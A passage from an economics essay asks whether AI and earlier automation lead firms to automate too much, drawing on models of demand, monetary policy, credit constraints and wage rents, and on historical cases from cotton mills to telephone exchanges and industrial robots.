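Keeping everyone employed is harder than the right-hand column of the table suggests. In the simulation, AI raises what the economy can produce by only about 0.4% in the first year, while the labour share drops by 1.5 percentage points. Firms will keep employing everyone only if real wages fall by about 2%. Money wages don't fall at full employment in the model, so prices have to rise by about 2%.

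In Fornaro and Wolf's model, AI raises inflation at first. This is surprising because higher productivity usually lowers costs, and Kevin Warsh, who was in line to chair the Federal Reserve when they were writing, had argued that AI would hold prices down for that reason. In the model, higher productivity pushes prices down, but AI also reduces the demand for labour, and the second effect is initially stronger. Inflation is highest with technologies that replace many workers for a small gain in productivity. After several years the productivity effect becomes stronger, and inflation drops slightly below target.

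A central bank that accepts none of this early inflation has to keep interest rates high enough to cause unemployment. It could then face rapid productivity growth, rising prices and a weak job market at once, and no single interest rate would be right for both prices and jobs.

The natural rate rises at first because firms borrow to build machines, so the floor on interest rates doesn't matter until later. Once firms have built the machines, investment slows, workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption, and the natural rate falls below its starting level. In the simulation with safe bonds, it ends at −0.4%, about 0.9 percentage points below where it started.

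The economy reaches the floor in this example largely because it starts so close to it. Fornaro and Wolf assume a safe real rate of 0.5% and, for simplicity, a floor of zero on the real rate. If people expected 2% inflation, the central bank could cut the real rate to −2%. With that floor and everything else unchanged, their equations imply that capital's share would have to rise by about ten points, rather than about two, before the floor became a constraint. The shift in the Citrini memo is also roughly ten points.

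On the other hand, spending in the model responds very strongly to interest rates. A permanent cut of less than one percentage point turns a 7% fall in output into a 10% rise. If real households and firms respond less, the central bank would need larger cuts and would reach the floor sooner. The model shows convincingly that a large enough shift in income could leave the central bank with no room to cut rates, but it gives only a rough idea of how large that shift would have to be.

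### Unemployment without unequal households

Automation can cause unemployment even when it doesn't shift income from workers to owners who spend less of it. Fornaro and Wolf (2021), in *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation*, had earlier shown this in a model where all households are identical. Automation reduces the number of people firms need to meet a given level of demand, and in the case the paper focuses on, building the machines doesn't create enough work to offset the jobs lost. The central bank then has to raise demand above its old level, and if the floor on interest rates prevents this, each further advance in automation eliminates more jobs.

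In this version, total spending can be too low even if it hasn't fallen, so studies that measure only lost sales, like those in the clerk's town, could miss the problem. However, Fornaro and Wolf note that Benjamin Moll and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a 2021 model in which automation raises both the demand for labour and the natural interest rate.

The two papers also differ in how interest rates affect automation. In the 2026 model, firms automate every task they can, while in the 2021 model they compare the cost of machines with the cost of workers, and low interest rates make machines cheaper. If a central bank keeps rates low for a long time to protect jobs from automation, employment first rises because demand increases, but once firms have had time to invest, they may automate more.

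That need not be bad for workers. The 2021 model can have two stable outcomes with full employment. In one, interest rates are high, firms use few machines, and wages are low. In the other, rates are low, firms automate heavily, and strong demand keeps everyone working at higher wages. A large, sustained stimulus can move the economy from the first to the second.

Weak demand can also show up as low productivity instead of unemployment. After the 2008 financial crisis, British employment recovered fairly quickly while investment, productivity and real wages stayed weak. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that British firms may have used cheap labour in place of machines. Ferlaino (2026) argues in *The Dampened Automation Buffer* that the same substitution cushions employment when a central bank raises interest rates.

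When interest rates are at their floor, a central bank in the 2021 model can choose between heavy automation with some unemployment and full employment with low wages. It would reach full employment by *raising* interest rates, which makes machines too expensive. This works much like a tax on automation, and the economy loses the productivity that the machines would have provided. Government spending can avoid the choice by raising demand directly.

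### How much a central bank can offset

The main objection to a demand-based case against automation is that central banks are already responsible for replacing missing demand. If they do this well, each firm's effect on total spending changes the interest rate but not total output. When the clerk stops buying lunches, the central bank can set a slightly lower rate, which helps borrowers and hurts savers, so the externality is again a price effect.

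American conditions in late 2026 support this objection. The Federal Reserve (2026) voted unanimously to raise its target range in September and kept it at 3.75% to 4% on October 28 (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). Its October statement described strong productivity growth, robust investment, elevated inflation and little change in unemployment. A central bank that is raising rates to restrain spending still has the means to encourage it, so if automation had reduced demand that autumn, the Federal Reserve could have raised rates less.

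Some of this resembles the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's boom. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, market commentators partly attributed higher government bond yields to heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure. But the resemblance is incomplete because hiring was keeping pace with the workforce, and the minutes also report that geopolitical tensions had pushed up energy prices. High inflation in 2026 is therefore not good evidence that AI was displacing workers.

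A rate near 4% leaves considerable but limited room to cut. The Federal Reserve cut its rate by about five percentage points between September 2007 and December 2008 and still reached the floor. At the floor, central banks can buy bonds to lower long-term rates, and governments can spend more. Korinek and Simsek judged that such measures had only limited success after the 2008 financial crisis. They also found that a higher inflation target would make the floor bind less often, since it would allow lower real rates.

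Monetary policy has other limits even when rates are well above zero. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada study, models two sectors in which money wages do not fall easily. In the model, AI reduces the demand for labour in the short run and causes unemployment unless the central bank eases policy. This happens whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive at their existing tasks. But the central bank has only one interest rate and can't direct spending to the sector that needs it. A rate cut large enough to restore full employment among claims clerks may also increase demand for nurses and electricians who are already fully employed, and so raise prices.

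Farhi and Werning point out that good monetary policy can close every wedge in simple models with one sector and flexible wages, but usually can't when there are several sectors or sticky wages. They also show that a country with a fixed exchange rate or a shared currency can't set its own interest rate to suit local conditions. The clerk's town has the same problem. If the insurer was the town's largest employer, local cafés may close even while the national economy is at full employment and the central bank is right not to act. That efficiency loss is real, but a national tax on automation would be a poorly targeted response.

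A central bank may also misjudge how much demand the economy needs. Lenzu (2026) argues that AI can change how prices respond to shifts in supply and demand even when the usual measures of spare capacity look the same. Lenzu adds that AI may alter potential output, the benchmark for judging whether spending is too high or too low. If AI raised potential output by 10% and officials recognised only half of the increase, they could raise rates while people were still looking for work.

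These limits leave a narrower externality than the one in the Citrini memo or the March layoff model. Where monetary policy works, even a large initial loss of sales causes little waste through total demand. The waste is greatest where the floor on interest rates binds, or where a national interest rate can't help workers and customers in a particular sector or region. Workers can also lose without any shortage of demand. The clerk, who still has the same mortgage, may find a job quickly in a fully employed economy but earn much less than before.

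## Losses from automation that run through labour and credit markets

Even if the central bank replaces every dollar of missing demand, so that total output doesn't fall, the clerk's layoff may still make the economy poorer for two reasons that don't depend on what happens to the café. She may need a loan to get through a year of retraining, and no bank may be willing to give her one. Her old wage may also have been higher than her time was worth to any other employer, in which case the insurer's saving overstates the economy's.

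### When price effects stop cancelling

Price changes do no overall harm if one side gains what the other loses and nothing else of value changes. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed that price changes usually have other effects when people can't insure themselves fully or can't see the quality of what they buy. They also alter conditions that no individual sets, such as the average ability of job applicants, the time it takes to find work, or how well savings protect a household in a bad year. When one of these conditions gets worse, no buyer or seller makes a matching gain.

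To test whether a government could do better, Greenwald and Stiglitz add a tiny tax to an economy that has none, compensate everyone who loses, and check whether any money is left. A tiny tax wastes almost nothing because the purchases it discourages were barely worth making, so money is left over whenever the tax improves one of these shared conditions. In one of their examples, insured drivers don't bear the full cost of their accidents, so a small tax on alcohol that makes accidents rarer is worthwhile. The government should raise the tax until the extra harm to drinkers equals the extra benefit from fewer accidents.

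One employer's layoffs lower wages only slightly, but they do so for every worker in the occupation. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that the total effect doesn't vanish as the economy grows.

Suppose the insurer's software lowers clerks' pay this year and raises nurses' pay, because cheaper insurance leaves people with more to spend on care. Next year, some clerks earn more because they have retrained as nurses, and their competition lowers established nurses' pay. A clerk who retrains loses $1,000 this year and gains $1,100 next year, while an established nurse gains $1,000 and then loses $1,100, so the two amounts cancel in each year.

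The nurse has savings that earn 5%, so $1,000 now is worth $1,050 next year to her, and she ends up $50 worse off. The clerk has no savings and can't borrow. She would be willing to repay $1,300 next year for $1,000 today, so she ends up $200 worse off. If the insurer gains only $100 from the extra automation, the nurse and clerk could pay it to forgo that automation and still come out ahead. If the clerk could borrow at 5%, she would be $50 better off, which would offset the nurse's loss and leave the insurer's $100 as a net gain.

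The general theory doesn't settle whether a correction should reduce automation or increase it. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, constructed two economies in which people choose how to produce before they know which of two futures will arrive, and nobody can buy insurance. Everybody would be better off if they all took slightly more risk in one economy and slightly less in the other. The problem disappears when everyone faces the same prospects, because nobody then values money in a particular future more than anyone else does. Automation harms clerks but not nurses, so that exception doesn't apply, but showing that firms automate too much rather than too little requires a more specific model.

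### Workers who can't borrow while they change jobs

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) build such a model in *Inefficient Automation*. Firms can automate only some occupations. Automation lowers pay in those occupations, so workers there want to move to others, but chances to move come at random. Moving may involve a period without work, and the workers' skills are worth less in the new occupation. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery but can't.

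Firms weigh the costs and benefits of automation over time at the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who have savings. A firm's owners are usually wealthy, since the richest tenth of American households hold close to 90% of company shares. Firms therefore give too little weight to the early years, when automation hurts displaced workers most and they most need money. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about equality. Their argument doesn't require a shortage of spending. Wages in the model always adjust, and workers leave their old jobs because the pay has fallen.

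In this model, automation is inefficient only if workers are both slow to change jobs and unable to borrow freely. With free borrowing, the timing of their income wouldn't matter. If they could change jobs instantly, their pay would drop straight to its new level and stay there, and they would have no later recovery to borrow against. A clerk whose pay falls for good loses more than one whose pay recovers, but in the model her loss justifies slowing automation only on grounds of fairness.

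To measure the effect, Beraja and Zorzi fit a richer version of the model to the United States from 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. The table lists the settings that matter most for displaced workers.

| Feature of the model | Setting |
|---|---|
| Eventual pay advantage of occupations that firms can't automate | about 57% |
| Time for half of the pay gap to open | 15 years |
| Workers who change occupation each year, at the start | 10% |
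| Productivity lost in a first change of occupation | 18% |
| Average time out of work during a change | about 16 weeks |
| Unemployment benefit | 40% of previous pay |
| Borrowing | none |

About 32% of households in the model have almost no savings, which is close to the American figure even though Beraja and Zorzi didn't set out to match it.

Without intervention, firms take 16 years to complete half of their eventual automation. The best policy stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, reaches 6.5% to 7% after a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. There is no reason to tax automation permanently, because workers eventually finish moving to new occupations, and new generations choose theirs with the machines already in place.

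Workers who start in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, partly because the tax makes firms less valuable. The overall gain is 0.20%, or $100 a year for someone who consumes $50,000 a year.

The policy leaves some people worse off. In the simpler model, the government can help some people without hurting anyone if it also discourages some displaced workers from moving, which protects pay in the occupations they would have entered. The richer model leaves out this second measure because programmes that steer workers between jobs have a mixed record. Its result therefore depends on how much weight each group's welfare gets. Beraja and Zorzi choose weights that would give the government no reason to redistribute if markets worked perfectly.

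Their robustness checks give overall gains between 0.19% and 0.29%. When workers change occupation less often, those in automated jobs benefit more from the tax, but the overall gain stays at 0.20%, because slower movement lowers these workers' consumption without making it recover much faster. The narrow range probably understates the uncertainty. The working paper (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) reported a gain of 4%, twenty times the 0.20% figure, so the size of the gain seems to depend heavily on how the model is built.

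The government could also make displaced workers as well off as the tax does by giving them wage supplements of about $19,000 each, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total for a workforce the size of 1980's. Most of that is a transfer from taxpayers and doesn't use up resources, but it is still a very large sum to raise.

The mechanism may also be weaker for AI than for earlier machines. Beraja and Zorzi expect it to matter most for cashiers, drivers and factory workers, who tend to have little cash in reserve. Software that processes language affects better-paid people who can borrow more easily, although a manager who has lost their salary and has a large mortgage may also struggle to get a loan.

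### Why a wage can exceed what a worker's time is worth

In the second failure, which doesn't depend on credit, the insurer compares the cost of software with the wage rather than with the opportunity cost of labour. Economists call the difference between the wage and the opportunity cost of labour a rent.

Rents have several sources. An employer that can't watch its staff closely may pay an efficiency wage, which is above the going rate, so that they have something to lose if caught slacking. A union can bargain for a share of profits, and where it takes months to find a replacement, an experienced employee can ask for more. Licensing rules keep competitors out of some occupations. Payroll taxes distort the decision to automate in the same way, even though the worker gets nothing extra. If $500 of the monthly cost of an employee goes to the government, the employer saves that $500 by automating,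 but the government loses it.

A high wage isn't always a rent. Extra pay for dangerous work makes up for the danger, and people with scarce skills may produce more.

An employer with the power to hold down wages can also automate too much. Suppose a company dominates the local labour market and employs 50 clerks at $4,000 a month. To attract one more, it has to offer $4,020 and give the other 50 the same raise. The extra clerk therefore adds $5,020 a month to its wage bill, so the company would rather buy software that does the same work for $4,500, even though a clerk would do it for $4,020.

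In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model automation when some jobs pay more than workers' opportunity cost. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016, American firms automated jobs that paid, on average, about 35% more than this cost.

Imagine a claims adjuster who earns $4,050 a month at the insurer and could earn $3,000 elsewhere, which is a rent of 35%. If software can do her work for $3,500, the insurer saves $550 and she loses $1,050, so together they are $500 a month worse off. For each job that a firm automates,

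net gain = employer's saving − worker's lost rent

With a rent of this size, automation has to cut the cost of the work by more than 26% before the economy gains anything.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, eliminating jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere makes an economy less efficient, because an employer keeps hiring until the last worker brings in only as much as she costs. If adjusters are expensive, an insurer hires too few of them, and each one produces $4,050 worth of work a month. Automation moves an adjuster to a job where she produces $3,000 worth.

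Acemoglu and Restrepo's result requires an obstacle that keeps pay from adjusting fully, such as a national union contract or a licensing board. Without one, the adjuster and the insurer could agree on $3,200 and avoid the waste. She would rather stay for $3,200 than leave for $3,000, and the insurer would rather pay her $3,200 than spend $3,500 on software. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that some forms of bargaining lead to an efficient number of jobs. An efficiency wage is also an obstacle, because at $3,200 the adjuster would have little to lose and the insurer could no longer rely on her effort.

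### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

If a firm could automate either of two equally difficult jobs, it would start with the one that pays more. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore expect automation to fall most heavily on jobs with high rents. They can test this by comparing pay changes within a group of similar workers, such as men in their forties without a degree. If automation only reduced demand for the group, pay should fall by a similar percentage for everyone in it. If automation also eliminated the group's high-rent jobs, pay should fall most for its higher earners.

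They found the second pattern, with wages falling most between the 70th and 95th percentiles within groups exposed to automation. The lowest earners had no rents to lose, and some of the very best-paid jobs may have been impossible to automate. A separate test used indirect measures of rents, including pay differences between industries for similar workers and quit rates, since few people leave a job that overpays them. By these measures too, exposed groups moved into jobs with lower rents.

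Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised American productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of this, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3%. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu said in a May 2026 university news report on the paper (MIT SHASS, *Study*).

The range is wide, and it depends on how much of the pay difference between jobs reflects rent rather than skill. One indirect measure of rent is the fall in pay after people lose a job, but pay can also fall because their skills are useless to a new employer. Losing an employer that paid unusually well explains about half of the fall in earnings among people laid off from American manufacturing firms, and less than half among displaced workers in general. Workers whose skills lose value suffer a real loss. But unlike a rent that a contract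 protects, the pay for a skill can fall when a machine starts to compete, and some workers then keep their jobs at the lower wage.

### So-so automation

The size of the employer's saving also matters to workers who keep their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that the threat to workers comes from "so-so" technologies, not "brilliant" ones. So-so technologies are just good enough for firms to adopt and not much better than the people they replace.

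Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. It takes work away from people, but it also lowers costs, which allows firms to sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. The first effect is the same whether the technology is much cheaper than the worker or only slightly cheaper. If software does the adjuster's job for $3,900 a month, she loses her job and the insurer saves $150 a month, which it can use to cut premiums, expand or pay its owners. If the software costs $1,000 a month, she still loses her job, but the insurer saves $3,050.

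So-so automation is wasteful in combination with rents, not in itself. The $3,900 software would make the economy $150 a month richer if the adjuster could earn $4,050 elsewhere, but it makes the economy $900 a month poorer when her next job pays $3,000.

At $1,000, the economy gains $2,000 a month, although the adjuster still loses $1,050. Very cheap and capable AI therefore weakens this efficiency argument, at least for jobs with moderate rents, but does not affect the argument about fairness. The estimates for 1980 to 2016 cover welding robots and office software whose cost savings were often modest, so applying the figure of 60% to 90% to AI would require new evidence on what AI saves.

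The clerk's case is less favourable than the adjuster's, because her layoff produced a net gain of only $500 a month. If the best job she could find had paid $900, the result would have been a net loss of $100. Whether a layoff produces a net gain or a net loss therefore depends on what the displaced worker goes on to earn.

### How much income displaced workers recover

The best-known evidence comes from Pennsylvania in the 1980s, when many factories there were closing or shrinking. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, combined administrative records of workers' pay with data on their employers. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms suffered lasting losses averaging 25% of their annual earnings. These losses varied little by age and sex, but more by local job market and former industry. They were large even for workers who found jobs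 at similar firms.

Later evidence is broadly similar. People who lost their jobs in Washington State during the 2007 to 2009 recession still earned about 16% less than comparable workers five years later. But *Why do earnings fall with job displacement*, a 2014 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, cites several studies that question whether job loss itself causes large and persistent losses. People at a failing firm may have been heading for lower pay anyway, and Jacobson and colleagues did find that earnings began to fall before the workers left. However, a firm in trouble may cut hours and bonuses before it cuts staff, so the early fall could also be part of the harm from displacement.

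These figures are estimates of the income replacement rate, η. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the Pennsylvania study when they introduce η, but their numerical example assumes that displaced workers recover only 30% of their wages. A lasting loss of 25% implies that they recover 75%. The table reworks the seven-firm example with a 75% recovery, again assuming that workers' new pay matches what they produce and that idle time has no value.

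| | 30% of wages recovered | 75% of wages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms automate | 65% | 68% |
| Best for the firms jointly | 35% | 57% |
| Best when buyers and workers count equally with owners | 0% | 45% |

The over-automation gap shrinks from 30 points to 11, and the excess over the level of automation that is best for everyone shrinks from 65 points to 23. Both fall by almost two thirds because they are proportional to the share of wages that displaced workers don't recover. The excess is still about twice as large as the gap.

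A recovery rate of 75% could be too low or too high for AI. Long-serving workers in a declining industrial region probably lose more than most people who are laid off. But research on earnings after a layoff tends to follow people who stay in the workforce, which leaves out those who never work again. The 25% loss is also a long-run average, and incomes are lower while people are still looking for work. Since losses in Pennsylvania were worse where the local job market was weak, layoffs that hit the same occupations everywhere at once could leave people with fewer jobs to move to.

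The timing of workers' losses matters as well as their average size. The borrowing problem comes from early losses that workers later make up. Permanent losses can't justify slower automation in Beraja and Zorzi's model, but in Acemoglu and Restrepo's they count in full against automation if they consist of lost rents.

### Competition, slumps and monetary policy

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that their mechanism, unlike these two, requires competing firms. A monopolist that pays efficiency wages, or whose former workers can't borrow, still automates too much. The table lists two further conditions.

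| Source of the loss | Needs competing firms? | Needs a slump? | Remains under perfect monetary policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by rival firms | Yes | No | Yes, but largely as a price effect |
| Too little total spending | No | Yes | No |
| Displaced workers who can't borrow | No | No | Yes |
| Wages above the opportunity cost of labour | No | No | Yes |

Automation can weaken total spending even without competition, because a monopolist also ignores the sales that other industries lose when it lays off workers. Comparing markets with more and less competition could test the first explanation, that firms automate because some of the lost sales fall on their rivals. If insurers without local competitors replaced their clerks as readily as insurers with many, that explanation would be unlikely.

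A slump makes the last two problems worse because displaced workers have fewer good jobs to move to and banks lend more cautiously. A central bank that keeps the economy at full employment therefore reduces both problems but can't eliminate them. A lower interest rate doesn't help someone who can't get a bank loan, and the adjuster's employer still compares the cost of software with a wage of $4,050.

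The four losses also overlap. The $1,050 that the adjuster loses each month is a rent, may be the reason she needs a loan, and is money that the café and her old employer's rivals no longer receive. Adding up separate estimates of the four losses would count part of that $1,050 several times.

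## What earlier waves of automation did to demand

Workers have been losing jobs to machines for more than two centuries, and each explanation of the damage predicts a different aftermath.

| Main effect of automation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| A spiral of layoffs and lost sales, as in the Citrini memo | National spending and employment fall together and stay down |
| Prices adjust slowly and the central bank does too little | Hours worked fall across the country, then recover within a few years |
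| Local businesses lose customers | Shops and services near the layoffs cut jobs while other places gain |
| Workers can't easily move or borrow | Particular people lose for years while national totals grow |
| Only prices change | Some goods get cheaper and jobs shift between industries, with no lasting loss of output |

Automation can affect demand in several ways at once. National figures show whether total spending fell, but there have been few large waves of automation, and most overlapped with wars, slumps or changes in policy. Comparisons between towns supply many more cases. But they show only how much worse one town did than another, so they miss any loss or gain that all towns shared.

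Neither kind of evidence shows directly whether firms automated too much, because nobody can observe how the same economy would have fared with less automation.

### Cotton and the "Engels' pause"

British inventors mechanised cotton spinning between the 1760s and the 1780s. Yarn prices fell by more than three quarters between the mid-1780s and 1812, and cheap yarn at first created work for hand weavers. Power looms then replaced hand looms. By George Henry Wood's estimates, published in 1910, Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in 1820 and only 43,000 in 1850, while the number of cotton factory workers rose from 126,000 to 331,000. Total employment in the two groups hardly changed, although the industry used about five times as much raw cotton in 1850 as in 1820.

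The mills could sell so much more because cheaper cloth attracted more customers, and more than half of their output went abroad. They were much like the seven firms that export everything they make. British weavers had never bought much of what the mills produced, so their poverty had little effect on the mills' sales. The weavers still lost heavily, because their pay collapsed long before most of them left the trade. Spinners and weavers in India also lost work, and British figures leave out those losses.

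David Ricardo, who used Say's law to deny that a whole economy could produce too much, had once believed that machines benefited workers as well as owners. He retracted that view in 1821, in a chapter on machinery he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

In his example, a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessities. His profit is still £2,000, which he consumes as usual, so only £5,500 remains for the next year's wages and he can employ fewer than half as many people.

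The workers in this example lose their jobs because the capitalist has put the capital that would have paid their wages into a machine, not because anyone lacks customers. Machinery can therefore hurt workers even if Say's law holds. Ricardo expected the harm to be smaller in practice, since inventions spread gradually and firms buy machines mostly with new savings. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought capital would then go abroad.

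*Engels' Pause* (Allen 2009) estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845, just as this period of slow wage growth was ending.

Allen's explanation is that machinery made capital more profitable, and that capitalists invested much of their extra income until there was enough capital to raise wages too. In terms of Kalecki's equation, capitalists kept spending. Railway building alone took about 7% of British national income at its peak in 1847.

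Economic historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark (2005) produced a more optimistic wage series than the one Allen's account draws on. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, argued that workers and employers faced different prices. Workers spent most of their pay on food and rent, which became more expensive relative to the goods that employers sold. Wages therefore grew slowly relative to workers' living costs, but roughly kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of employers' goods, so the labour share of national income changed little.

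National output kept growing whether Crafts or Allen is right. If Crafts is right, little income moved from wages to profits, so the period can't show how a large shift would affect demand. If Allen is right, the period shows that investment can make up for weak consumer spending for decades, at least when there are mills and railways to build.

### Farms and the Great Depression

American farming displaced far more people. It employed 41% of the workforce in 1900, 21.5% in 1930 and 4% in 1970. Farmers owned about 250,000 tractors in 1920, more than 900,000 in 1930 and about 1.6 million in 1940.

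Most people who left farming in the 1920s found other work. But between 1929 and 1933 US output fell by more than a quarter and unemployment reached about 25%, and many Americans blamed machines. John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in a 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, though he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment".

*Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises* (Domenico Delli Gatti, Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues, 2012) gives a modern version of the argument. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Suppose better equipment lets farmers grow 10% more, and prices have to fall by 20% before customers will buy it all. Farm revenue then drops by 12%. Some farmers would do better in a city, but moving costs money, and their incomes have just fallen. So they stay and buy fewer manufactured goods.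 Factory workers then lose their jobs, which leaves even fewer city jobs for farmers to move to.

About a quarter of Americans lived on farms in 1930, and net farm income fell by roughly two thirds between 1929 and 1932. This resembles the example of the clerk's town, but on a national scale. If automation has ever caused total spending to collapse, the farm crisis is the most likely case.

However, the timing counts against this as the main cause of the slump. Farm productivity did not rise enough in three years to explain a two-thirds fall in farmers' income. Tractors also kept spreading after 1933, while output grew by more than 8% a year. The timing fits changes in money and banking better. The money supply shrank by about a third between 1929 and 1933 as thousands of banks failed, and the recovery began once the government had stabilised the banks and left the gold standard. Farmers'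 debts and inability to move probably made the slump worse.

Research on new technology in this period also suggests that machines were not the main cause of unemployment. Autor and Salomons (2017), in *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?*, cite work by Alexopoulos and Cohen, who found that technological progress created many jobs between the 1910s and the 1940s.

### The telephone exchanges

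The automation of telephone switching in the same years is easier to study because it removed a single occupation from one city at a time. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. Its operators, nearly all of them young white women, connected calls by plugging wires into a board. Over the next twenty years, telephone companies installed dial equipment in exchanges serving more than half of the national network. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared 261 smaller cities that changed to dial by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not.

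After a city switched to dial service, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Women who were already operators suffered most. Ten years later, they were less likely to have a job than operators in cities without dial service, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

Young women who entered the job market later were about as likely to work as those before them. Among those employed, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Restaurant jobs therefore grew, whereas the waiter in the clerk's town lost work. Operators who lost wages must have spent less at local businesses, but the sums were small, because operators held only about 2% of young women's jobs.

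The employment estimate is imprecise enough that a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs lies just inside the usual margin of error. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that wages fell, but they can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. A doctor who had been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone calls did not create the jobs, because AT&T usually raised its charges when it installed dial equipment, using the investment to justify the increase to regulators. Dialling also saved customers little time, less than an hour and a half a year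 for each business telephone.

In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after the change to dial telephones, and it fell more where the slump was deeper. The machines and the occupation were the same everywhere, so the difference suggests that displaced workers depend on other employers hiring. It also helps reconcile the two sides of the 1930s debate, because machines could have led to greater job losses during the slump without having caused it.

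AT&T was typically the only telephone company in a large city, so the prospect of rivals bearing the lost sales can't explain why it automated. Manual exchanges were becoming very expensive as networks grew, and that was enough reason to replace them. This shows that rapid automation can happen without rivalry. It doesn't disprove the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, since competing companies might have automated even faster.

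### The scare of the 1960s

Fear of automation returned as computers and automatic machine tools spread and American unemployment stayed above 5% from 1960 to 1964. Congress responded in 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966.

The Commission found that productivity growth had accelerated, from about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War to about 3% after it. When productivity grows faster, spending must also grow faster to keep everyone employed. If output per hour grows by 3% a year and the workforce by 1.5%, real spending has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady. If spending grows by only 3.5%, about one worker in a hundred becomes surplus each year, even though sales are rising.

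The Commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". In its view, new machines largely determined who lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. The official figures support this. Unemployment fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% in 1966 while productivity kept growing quickly.

But the government helped raise demand by cutting taxes in 1964 and increasing military spending from 1965 as the Vietnam War escalated. The Commission also expected demand to keep up with technology only if public policy was adequate. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can offset this much automation, but weak evidence about what would have happened if it had not tried.

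### Robots, by area and nationwide

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, by their exposure to industrial robots. A zone's exposure depended on which industries it had and how quickly robot technology was advancing in each. The most exposed zones were not on a different trend from the others before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining for other reasons.

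The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007, according to MIT Sloan, which reports results for 722 commuting zones. In an average zone, this reduced the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. Each robot reduced local employment by about six jobs.

The national estimates are about half as large, at 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42% for wages. WITA's *Robots and jobs* explains that a robot in one area can lower production costs, which benefits people elsewhere. For example, a cheaper car leaves a family in another state with more to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo have to model trade between areas to estimate these gains, so the national figures depend more on assumptions than the local ones do.

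Even the national estimate is a loss, so cheaper goods did not fully make up for the displaced work. But the loss is small for 17 years. By comparison, the share of Americans in work fell by more than four percentage points in about two years during the recession that began in late 2007.

The local estimates combine the factory jobs that robots replaced with any jobs that local shops lost as a result. The decline of coal mining in the 1980s gives an idea of the size of the second effect. In *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (2005), Dan Black, Terra McKinnish and Seth Sanders estimated that every ten mining jobs lost in four Appalachian states led to the loss of another 3.5 in local construction, shops and services. Falling energy prices caused these layoffs, not automation, but laid-off workers spend less locally in either case. The preceding boom had a smaller effect, with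 every ten new mining jobs adding fewer than two local ones.

Other kinds of automation look less harmful. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023) used patents to measure automation of all kinds and found that it raised total local employment over the following five years. All of the gain was in services, and workers in areas with a lot of repetitive manufacturing work were worse off. The effect also became less positive over time. Robots may be unusually labour-replacing, which would explain most of the difference between the two studies.

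To find out where the compensating jobs appear, Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used four decades of data on industries in many countries. When an industry becomes more productive, jobs can change in four ways:

- The industry needs fewer people for each unit, but its lower prices may increase sales.
- Its customers and suppliers may grow. Cheaper steel, for example, helps car makers.
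- Spending shifts between industries as relative prices change.
- Higher total income raises demand for everything.

One study found that industries lose jobs when they automate, but that job gains in their customer industries and from higher total demand reverse the loss. It also found that the labour share falls in the automating industries, and that other industries do not make up for that fall.

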